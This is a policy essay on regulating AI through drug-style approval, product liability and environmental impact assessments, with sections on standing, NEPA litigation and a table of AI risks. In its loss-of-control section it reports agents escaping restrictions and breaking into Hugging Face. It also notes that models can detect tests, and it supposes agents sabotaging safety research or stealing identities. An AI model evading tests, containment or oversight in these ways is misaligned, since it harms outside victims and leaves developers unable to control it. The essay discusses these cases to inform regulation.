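The FDA has recently moved towards faster approval. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, who then helped to lead the agency, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that it would normally ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two main trials. Congress had permitted this since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, a single trial will pass it once in 40 times, and two independent trials will both pass it about once in 1,600. Confirmatory evidence should close some of that gap, depending on its quality. BioSpace's *It's Official* notes that Prasad and Makary saw a strong theoretical case for two trials as a guard against false positives. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval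 of drugs*, the legal scholar Patricia Zettler said that critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often.

### Approval need not end lawsuits

Shavell wanted approved companies to remain open to lawsuits, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes exempt them. American law leaves makers of brand-name drugs open to lawsuits but exempts makers of some medical devices.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the FDA had approved. Diana Levine had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The label warned of the danger but did not rule out that method. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for using the approved wording. The court disagreed, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. Wyeth had reason to do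 so after at least 20 earlier amputations.

A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court had ruled the other way in a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review for devices, and the 1976 device law expressly bars states from adding safety requirements. The court held that this bar covered claims for damages. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the federal rules, but they generally can't sue on the ground that the approved design should have been safer.

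Few devices get this protection. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and granted 32 in 2005. That same year it cleared 3,148 devices through a much quicker route, in which it mainly checks whether a device is similar to one already on sale. Patients can usually sue over devices cleared this way. It makes some sense to protect a company only where officials have examined its product closely.

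The two arrangements give companies different reasons to keep looking for danger. Under *Wyeth*, approval is a minimum, and a manufacturer that learns of a new hazard can be liable for keeping quiet about it. Lawsuits also reveal evidence that officials haven't seen. Those over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, released internal analyses showing that Alzheimer's patients who took the drug died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo. But a jury sees the injured patient and not the patients the product helped, so companies may add too many warnings or abandon useful products.

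Under *Riegel*, a company that follows the rules can plan with more certainty, but it also faces less liability for flaws that officials missed. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, was prone to fracture. The FDA had approved it as a modification of an earlier device, without a new human trial. A judge dismissed patients' suits in 2009 because of *Riegel*, although Medtronic later paid $268m to settle. If a legislature uses preemption to give AI developers similar protection, it should limit that protection to the risks and the version that officials examined, because one careful review could otherwise shield developers from suits over years of lightly tested updates.

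### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell warn against copying drug approval without checking what makes it work. Drug approval depends on a definable product, measurable risks, and officials who can observe development and enforce a ban. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought it might later.

A drug is a particular molecule, and the FDA judges it for the uses on its label. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, therefore concluded that the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

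Lawmakers have since become better at defining what counts as a new model. In July 2025 the European Commission suggested that a firm which modifies a model should generally count as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is clear, but it doesn't track danger very well. In 2023 researchers removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Applications can be hard to define too, since customers may configure the same one differently, as Workday's customers do.

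Measuring the risk is probably the hardest part. Drug regulators know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. Comparable figures don't exist for AI catastrophes, so nobody can yet calculate a sensible threshold as Isakov and colleagues did for cancer drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage giants before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not imagine house prices falling as far as they did.

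Since 2024, it has become easier to show that an AI model can do something dangerous, but harder to be confident that it won't. Tests of specific abilities have improved. For example, a 2025 test of practical virology found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. But unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

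AI Now's best argument for requiring tests anyway is that regulation helps produce good tests. Before the FDA demanded evidence, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. AI Now wants developers to demonstrate benefits as well as safety, since officials cannot weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured.

Development has become somewhat easier to observe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Very large training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide. But developers can greatly improve an existing model with much less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had turned an existing model into its R1 reasoning model for about $294,000, not counting the millions it had spent on the original.

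The last assumption has become less true as more capable models have appeared with open weights, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI itself released two in August 2025. The FDA's recovery of nearly 98% of the elixir left much less for people to drink, but recovering 98% of the copies of a model would achieve very little, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more. A ban on unapproved release can still work for a model that stays on its developer's computers, and for open models if officials act before the first download. The ban also needs other countries to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell offer some encouragement, noting that Europe moved towards America's stricter drug rules rather than the reverse.

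They expect any workable system to develop through experiment, as drug regulation did over most of a century. This approach is reasonable for hiring software or medical chatbots, where officials can start with records and incident reports and require approval before release if those prove inadequate. It is riskier for weapons knowledge, as they acknowledge, because the worst outcomes may leave little chance to correct the rules. Congress strengthened drug law in 1938 and 1962, both times after people died or were permanently injured.

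## Decide what to do when a harm belongs to nobody in particular: the environmental precedent

Some harms have no obvious victim. If a new highway drains a marsh, the birds cannot sue, and the people who enjoyed watching them may have lost nothing that a court would compensate. The United States deals with such harms partly through the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before building, funding or permitting it. If the study is poor, outsiders can challenge it in court.

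NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project, such as a highway that will destroy a marsh, as long as the agency has properly described the harm. This makes the law much weaker than drug approval. Its supporters hope that officials who have to examine the damage will sometimes avoid it, and that people who can read about it will object in time to prevent it.

### From exclusion to lawsuit

NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Agencies therefore sort them by likely effect and study only a few in depth. The table's figures come from *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) and predate several recent changes to the process.

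| Step | What happens | How common, and how long |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The agency places the action in a category that normally has no significant effect | About 95% of reviews; a day or two at some agencies, 177 days on average at the Forest Service |
| Short assessment | The agency checks whether the effects could be significant, and stops there if they could not | Nearly 5% of reviews; 1 to 18 months, depending on the agency |
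| Full statement | The agency compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing, and publishes a draft | Less than 1% of reviews; a median of 3.6 years up to the decision |
| Public comment | Anyone can comment on the draft, and the agency considers the comments before finishing the statement | Part of the 3.6 years |
| Decision | The agency records what it has chosen | Part of the 3.6 years |
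| Suit | An opponent asks a federal court to find the review inadequate | About one in 450 decisions; a median of 23 months |

An agency can avoid a full statement by changing the project so that its effects are no longer significant, for example by moving a highway away from a marsh. This gives officials a reason to reduce the damage, even though the law doesn't require them to.

NEPA contains no provision for lawsuits, so opponents of a project usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people challenge a federal agency's decision if it harms them. They therefore need a federal decision to challenge. NEPA doesn't require a study when a company builds on its own land, with its own money and without needing a federal permit.

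### How people with small losses got into court

In the 1960s Walt Disney's company planned a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley beside Sequoia National Park in California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued to stop it. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the club's concern for nature did not give it standing to sue, but accepted that spoiling a landscape could injure the people who used it. The club amended its complaint to mention members who visited the valley, and Disney never built the resort.

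Membership groups solve much of the problem of small stakes. A hiker won't spend $500,000 on a lawsuit to protect a view, but a group whose 500,000 members each pay $30 a year has $15m a year to spend. Since 1977, a group has been able to sue for its members if at least one of them, such as the hiker, could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members don't each have to take part. If the group beats the government, the government often has to pay the group's lawyers.

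Courts also relaxed the rules for people enforcing a procedural right, such as the right to a proper study. Plaintiffs normally have to show that winning would probably fix their problem. That is difficult under NEPA, because the agency could write a better study and approve the same project. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said that someone living next to a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental statement without showing that the statement would have stopped the dam.

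### Where standing still stops them

The plaintiffs in *Lujan* lost, though. They challenged a rule that let agencies fund projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. They hoped to return but had no definite plans, and the court held that this was not a concrete injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over violations, but the court held that Congress could not give everyone standing simply to make the government obey the law.

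Later rulings on standing went both ways. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who avoided a river because they reasonably feared a factory's mercury had standing, even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the environment. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged a rule that let the Forest Service skip public comment on small timber sales. The majority denied them standing because they had not identified a specific member who would visit a particular affected forest. The dissenting justices thought some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 or so members would surely visit one.

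The Supreme Court has remained strict about standing. In 2024 it unanimously held that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion lacked standing to challenge looser rules for an abortion drug, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 31, Issue 15* (2024). *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is probably more important for AI. A credit bureau's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages. The court did not consider a false and insulting entry in the company's own files a concrete injury to the rest.

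### How often people sue, and how often they win

Critics and defenders of NEPA disagree about whether lawsuits are common, largely because they count different things. The first three figures below are from Ruple and Race's analysis of government data for 2001 to 2013. The other two are from *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study of renewable energy.

| What is in the denominator | Share that ended up in court |
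|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions | 0.22% faced a suit |
| Full statements | 16.1% led to a ruling on their adequacy |
| Supplements to full statements | 28.9% led to such a ruling |
| Solar projects with full statements | Nearly a third faced a challenge |
| Wind projects with full statements | Half faced a challenge |

The 0.22% is accurate enough as a rough estimate, but it isn't much use to someone planning a wind farm, because most of the decisions behind it are exclusions for minor actions that nobody would bother to challenge. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, whose research Forest Policy Pub's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes, make the same objection. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting, studied over 1,400 cases in *The Procedural Hangover* and found that full environmental impact statements made up 1% of reviews but 37% of district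 court rulings. Challengers evidently concentrate on big projects, as opponents of European patents concentrate on valuable ones.

Most of these challengers are organised groups. Nonprofits took part in 75% of the judgments in the Breakthrough Institute's study, and three groups appeared in 48% of the rulings on projects to reduce wildfire risk. Relying on groups to challenge harms therefore means relying on what a few organisations and their donors care about, and other harms may go unchallenged.

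Agencies usually win in court. Ruple and Race counted 63.3% of outcomes as government wins and 18.6% as losses, with the rest neutral. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it in 26% of rulings. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there.

The institute concludes that most suits obstruct projects without improving them. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), by the law professor Eric Biber, rejects that inference. Many suits never produce a ruling in the database the institute used, and a low success rate doesn't show that the losing cases were frivolous. Biber adds that the threat of a suit may improve projects that never reach court. Courts also found 6.9% of full statements inadequate between 2005 and 2013, a substantial share for documents that took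 years to write.

### What the threat of a suit does to everyone else

The strongest complaint about NEPA is that the threat of a lawsuit leads agencies to write longer environmental impact statements, even when nobody has sued them. An agency can lose in court because its statement left something out, but not because the project was a bad idea, so its lawyers have more reason to add chapters than to remove them.

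Fear of litigation could delay projects more than the suits themselves do. If 16.1% of full statements lead to a ruling and each case holds up the project for 23 months, the average delay across all full statements is about 3.7 months. Preparing a full statement took an average of 4.5 years, so if fear of litigation accounts for more than about 7% of that time, it causes more delay than the suits. This rough calculation leaves out suits that settle, and some projects continue while a case is pending, but the direct delay would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

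Nobody knows how much of the 4.5 years is due to fear. Agencies also wait for funding, for field surveys and for developers to change their plans. Ruple and Race found that agencies that prepared statements faster tended to face more suits, so rushing may not help much. But they compared only a handful of agencies, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

The Breakthrough Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of a California forest to reduce wildfire damage. An environmental group sued in 2013 over the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge agreed that the Forest Service had not studied the owl properly and halted the work. The agency supplied more information, and the judge lifted the order in March 2018. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, a huge fire burned the whole area, including the owl's habitat.

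This case shows how delay can harm the environment. But the group had found a real flaw in the study, and the fire came more than two years after the judge lifted the order, so the lawsuit isn't entirely to blame.

### *Seven County* and the retreat from strict review

The Supreme Court sided with NEPA's critics in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal railway regulator approved it after preparing a 3,600-page statement. An appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because the regulator had not said enough about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage.

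The justices unanimously reversed that decision. They held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He also complained that opponents used the law as a "blunt and haphazard tool" to stop construction, as Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen* reports.

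At the same time, federal agencies were losing their common rules for environmental reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality, a small office that advises the president, had set these rules since 1978. A federal appeals court said in 2024 that the council lacked the authority to do so, and President Trump told the council in January 2025 to propose withdrawing the rules, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The council removed them in April 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026.

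NEPA still applies, but each agency now follows its own procedures, and some no longer promise the public a chance to comment on a draft. The Council on Environmental Quality's consultation on withdrawing its NEPA regulations suggests that comments are a weak substitute for lawsuits. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that the council received about 108,000 submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters, and that no submission changed its conclusion.

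So far, *Seven County* has mainly helped agencies. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, reviewed dozens of rulings and found that agencies had won more than 80% of them. When judges found a mistake, they often sent the study back without cancelling the approval. Agencies still lose if they are careless enough. One court threw out a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on.

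It is too early to say whether reviews have become quicker or worse. Most of these rulings concern studies that agencies wrote under the old regulations. Researchers will also find it hard to isolate the ruling's effect because Congress had already limited most statements to 150 pages in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* notes.

Congress has now gone further with a permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Sanders (2026) explained in *How the Senate permitting bill would weaken courts* that one section of the Senate's bill would prevent courts from stopping a project or a permit even after finding that it violated NEPA. If that section survived into the final text, a group that sued to protect a marsh could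 win a better study only after the project had destroyed it. Few groups would pay for such a lawsuit, so agencies could have less incentive to study harms carefully, even though their duty to study them would stay the same.

### Impact assessments for algorithms

Some lawmakers and scholars want to copy NEPA for AI by requiring algorithmic impact assessments, in which the organisation that builds or uses a system writes down what the system does, whom it could harm and how the organisation will reduce the danger. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* shows that the term covers quite different things. Campaigners usually mean a public document like NEPA's. Other versions go only to a regulator, as a light substitute for a licence, or stay inside the company as ordinary risk management.

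Few AI proposals require assessments to be published in full. A 2021 bill in Washington State would have invited public comment on draft assessments. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act would have let companies keep their full assessments private while the Federal Trade Commission published extracts from summaries. Neither has become law.

The most important law that requires assessments is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. An organisation must assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, which covers many automated decisions. It doesn't have to publish the result. Britain kept this duty when it left the Union, and has a similar one for the police.

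The British police duty has changed at least one organisation's behaviour. In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with lists of wanted people. They may have scanned about 500,000 faces. The system quickly deleted those that didn't match, so each person's loss was tiny. But Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who had seen one of the police vans, sued with support from Liberty, a civil liberties group.

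In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's impact assessment was deficient because it assumed the scanning did not infringe privacy rights. The judges also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force stopped the scanning but later resumed it under new policies, and joined London's police in commissioning independent tests for bias.

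This is close to how NEPA is supposed to work. A person with almost nothing at stake, backed by a group with lawyers, can ask a court to enforce a duty to study. However, the assessment did not alert Bridges to the scanning, since he had seen the van. He also won on the breadth of the officers' discretion and on equality law. The case is therefore better evidence for a duty that courts can enforce than for disclosure as such.

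Canada has a publication requirement closer to NEPA's. Since 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire before using a new system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the results. The answers determine which of four levels the system falls under, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The government tightened the directive in 2025 and gave existing systems until June 2026 to comply. The directive binds officials but is not a statute, and it doesn't cover private companies.

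The directive can change how a department uses a system, since a high score requires a human decision. But there is little evidence that publishing the assessments has led outsiders to challenge anything. By spring 2024 departments had published fewer than 20 assessments, while researchers at Western University in Ontario had found about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government. The directive probably did not apply to many of those 300, because they were too old or too remote from decisions about individuals.

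A department also has some control over whether it needs an assessment. Canada's immigration department has long said that Chinook, a tool that helps its officers process visa applications in bulk, does not make decisions. In 2023 a Federal Court judge accepted that an officer, not the software, had refused an Iranian applicant a work permit. American agencies can use exclusions in a similar way, but opponents can and do challenge those exclusions under NEPA.

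### Will disclosure find a challenger?

The best argument for public assessments is that people can't object to a system they have never heard of. Public assessments are most likely to help when a known body uses a system on a known group of people. If a city publishes its plan to score benefit claimants for fraud, a welfare charity can read it, and some of the charity's members will probably be claimants, who are in much the same position as the dam's neighbour in *Lujan*.

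A disclosure requirement may itself give some people standing to sue. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they said the law entitled them to see. But in *TransUnion*, it said that people who don't receive required information must also show that not having it had some further consequence for them. A legislature should therefore give the information to people who can use it, such as claimants who could appeal a score.

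The objection that disclosure creates paperwork also applies to many existing designs. When an organisation has to report whether it has "considered fairness", it can write several pages of reassuring prose, and a court can do little except check that the pages exist. Requiring a few measurements, such as how often the software rejects applicants over and under 40, would be more useful because a judge can easily tell whether an employer has made them. The Workday plaintiffs do not have these figures. Other disclosure duties, such as telling applicants that software assessed them, can help people who already have a personal claim.

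Somebody must also be able to enforce the duty to assess. NEPA's challengers can sue because a federal agency has to approve the project, but an American company can generally release an AI model without anyone's permission. A law that copied only NEPA's assessment would give outsiders a document but no agency decision to challenge. The law would also have to create a private right of action and let courts suspend a system until the company had done the study.

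Even then, the design would do little about catastrophic risks. Suppose a new model gave everyone in the United States a one in a million chance of dying in an attack within a year. About 340 people would be expected to die, but no individual could show much of an injury. In 2006 a federal appeals court accepted a one in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer as enough for standing, because it implied that two to four of an environmental group's members would become ill. After *Summers*, it is doubtful that other courts would follow. The nonprofits that sued five frontier developers in November may also have trouble establishing standing.

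A public assessment of such a model could also help people who want to build a weapon. Neighbours need to know exactly where a dam will flood, but a detailed account of how a model can assist with a weapon is useful mainly to people who want one. The developer would have to leave out details that a challenger would need to prove the case, but that an official with a security clearance could read.

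## Sort the main AI risks

The table applies the six questions to eleven risks under American law as of December 2026. "Party challenge" or "official screening" means the named method should be the main one, though a legislature can keep the other as a supplement. "New law first" means neither method would work yet, usually because nobody has the right or the information to bring a challenge and officials have nothing sensible to test.

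| Risk | Does anyone notice? | Is the stake large? | Is there a legal right? | Can they prove the cause? | Can the defendant pay? | Is it in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Usually | If pooled | Yes | Usually | Usually | Mostly | Party challenge |
| Defamation and misuse of likeness | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Partly | Party challenge |
| Injury to chatbot users | Usually | Yes | Disputed | Sometimes | Large firms can | No | Both |
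| Discrimination | Rarely | If pooled | Yes | Rarely | Usually | Mostly | New law first |
| Privacy | Rarely | If pooled | In some states | Sometimes | Usually | Partly | New law first |
| Large-scale manipulation | Rarely | No | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | New law first |
| Help with weapons | Only after an attack | Yes | Disputed | Rarely | Not for a large attack | No | Official screening |
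| Help with cyberattacks | Usually | Yes | Disputed | Rarely | Usually | Mostly | Both |
| Loss of control | Sometimes | Yes | Unclear | From company records | Not for a catastrophe | Not for a catastrophe | Both |
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Usually | Mostly | New law first |
| Concentration of power | Sometimes | For rivals | Only under competition law | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | New law first |

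### Copyright, defamation and likeness

Copyright is the easiest risk to leave to affected parties, because owners know what they own and the possible damages attract lawyers. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50m from Anthropic, or about $180,000 a song, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes a suit in which music publishers seek $3bn. Owners can still lose, even with a strong motive to sue. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint.

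Official screening would mainly help people whose work is less valuable. An American illustrator has to register a work before suing over it, and if she registers late, she usually loses the fixed damages that made the authors' case against Anthropic worth bringing. But Congress could change the damages rules much more cheaply than officials could inspect every developer's training data.

Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue for defamation, an old and fairly clear legal claim, though it can still fail. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the chatbot and Walters had suffered no losses. Many victims will never hear about such statements, since an employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant may not pass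 on the answer. Screening wouldn't help much, because no examiner can ask a chatbot about everybody, though people can at least check what it says about them.

Victims of faked sexual images have a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. Since May 2026 the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But a child may never learn that somebody has used an image generator to make sexual pictures of them. Testing can show whether a generator will make such pictures, so officials should screen for that ability even if they leave the rest of this risk to the victims. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for it, because testers otherwise risked committing a crime by producing the images.

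### Injuries to chatbot users

Families have plenty of motive to sue over a death, and states are now suing too, but all of these suits came after the injuries. In October 2026 eight states accused OpenAI of letting ChatGPT coach users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

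Officials could catch some of the failures earlier, because the basic test is easy to design. An examiner plays a distressed teenager and sees how the chatbot responds. The conversations would have to be long, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Even rare failures would affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the chatbot responded badly to one in 1,000 of them, it would fail 1,200 people a week.

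No test can cover everything that might go wrong over months of conversation, so families should keep the right to sue over the harms that tests miss. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, which weakens the case for relying on lawsuits alone. Still, companies added protections soon after families sued, and a checklist can become a formality. Victims in the European Union will have a clearer claim because product liability rules due to apply there from 9 December 2026 cover software and let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

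### Discrimination, privacy and manipulation

Job applicants already have a legal right not to suffer discrimination, but they lack the records that would show it. New law should therefore close this gap before regulators screen for discrimination themselves.

New York City has tried something closer to screening. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits. The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers could largely decide whether the law covered their software. A stricter law might work better, but a rejected applicant still couldn't learn from an audit of past data what happened to people like them.

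Privacy suits work where a statute gives people a claim. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. Illinois lets people sue a company that records the shape of their face without consent, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the plaintiffs 23% of Clearview, a stake then worth about $52m. They took shares because the company couldn't afford a large cash payment. Most other states give individuals no comparable claim.

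An official with broad powers can act faster than a court. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. This is a good argument for giving American officials similar powers, but it supports public enforcement more than pre-release screening, since ChatGPT had already been available for four months when Italy acted.

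People who have been manipulated may not know it. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them. A voter who changed sides after such an argument would have suffered no loss that courts normally compensate.

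Officials could measure how persuasive a model is, as a study published in *Science* in December 2025 did for 19 models with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. But there is no agreed limit on how persuasive a model should be, and the same skill might help people stop smoking. Letting a government decide which political arguments a chatbot can make would itself be dangerous. Legislators should first define what conduct is wrong, for example by banning undisclosed AI accounts or requiring developers to reveal when they have slanted a model's political answers. The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

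### Job loss and concentration of power

Screening is meant to find defects, and an AI system that takes people's jobs may not have any. A translator who loses work to a chatbot knows what happened and may have lost a career, but ordinary competition isn't a legal wrong. If officials refused to approve systems that would replace too many workers, they would have to predict each system's effect on employment, and would deny cheap translation to everyone who wanted it. Taxes, retraining and unemployment benefits can help the translator without anyone having to decide which system caused the loss.

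Some parties can already challenge concentration of power. A firm can sue a rival that breaks competition law, and officials review large mergers in advance. These tools can also hinder safety. For example, a recent suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

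Competition law generally doesn't stop a company from becoming powerful by building the best model, or a government from using AI to entrench itself. Limits on what officials may do with AI, which courts and legislators could enforce, seem a better place to start than an official screen, which would give the government more control over the technology even when the government is the danger. Some people would want a screen here too, since nobody can easily take power back from a company or faction that has seized it.

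### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Help with biological and chemical weapons is the clearest case for official screening. Of the six questions, only the one about the size of the stake gets a good answer, and officials can test for the danger before release. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons, and that its safeguards were incomplete.

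Cyberattacks call for both screening by regulators and action by affected parties. A company that suffers an attack usually notices, often has enough at stake to sue and can often repair the damage. But it can rarely tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Regulators can measure a model's hacking ability before release and give software makers time to fix the flaws found in testing. The main objection is that defenders need this ability as much as attackers do, so blocking a model could leave software less safe. Regulators could respond by giving defenders access first, but they would need the test results to know when to do so.

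Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer fails to stop it. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, during security tests inside OpenAI, agents found ways to communicate despite restrictions, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that both companies have acknowledged the incident. OpenAI took days to discover it, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The complaint also lists later incidents at other developers, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

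A company like Hugging Face is well placed to sue because it has engineers, lawyers and records of the break-in. A few such suits might persuade developers to contain their agents better. Whether it has the legal right to sue is less certain, because federal computer crime law lets a victim sue someone who intentionally broke into its systems, and it isn't obvious that anyone at OpenAI intended this.

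But the agents broke out before OpenAI offered them to any customer, so a screen that began at release would have come too late. Outsiders learn about a system used only inside a company if it causes trouble elsewhere or an employee speaks up. An agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research might have no outside victim for months. Officials therefore need to examine the most capable systems before a developer relies on them internally. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers can fairly object that inspections would slow research and give secrets to a government that might leak them, which is a reason to inspect only a few systems.

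### Weil's case for relying on liability

People have argued since 2023 about whether liability or licensing should guard against the worst AI risks. *The Risks of Risk-Based AI Regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) criticised the draft AI Act for trying to prevent harm through detailed duties on data quality and human oversight. It proposed liability as the main method, so that a firm that broke the law would have to know what had gone into its system and how to retrain it.

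Markus Anderljung and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They warned that developers might be unable to foresee a model's dangerous abilities, prevent its misuse or stop it from spreading. They proposed safety standards and reporting duties, and suggested that governments might need to license frontier models. Both papers can be right about different risks. Liability is better suited to a firm that trained its model on unlawful data than to one whose model could cause mass deaths.

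The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the boldest case for liability. He thinks it can be the main way to control even catastrophic risks. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) starts from the enormous disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is. Unless legislators can first agree roughly how large the danger is and how much to spend on preventing it, any safety rule they write will probably be much too weak or much too strict.

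Liability requires no such agreement. A developer that believes its model is safe can release it, and pays only if the model causes harm. This leaves the decision to the developer, which usually knows the most about the model. Liability also gives the developer a reason to keep looking for problems after release, which approval alone does not.

Weil doesn't think ordinary negligence law is enough. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the developer had used well-established safety methods, but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. Weil therefore wants strict liability, at least where nobody else is responsible.

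A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design shows how this might work. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer missed. Under the bill, the developer would still have to pay if the victims showed that a person who did the same thing would have committed a legal wrong, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

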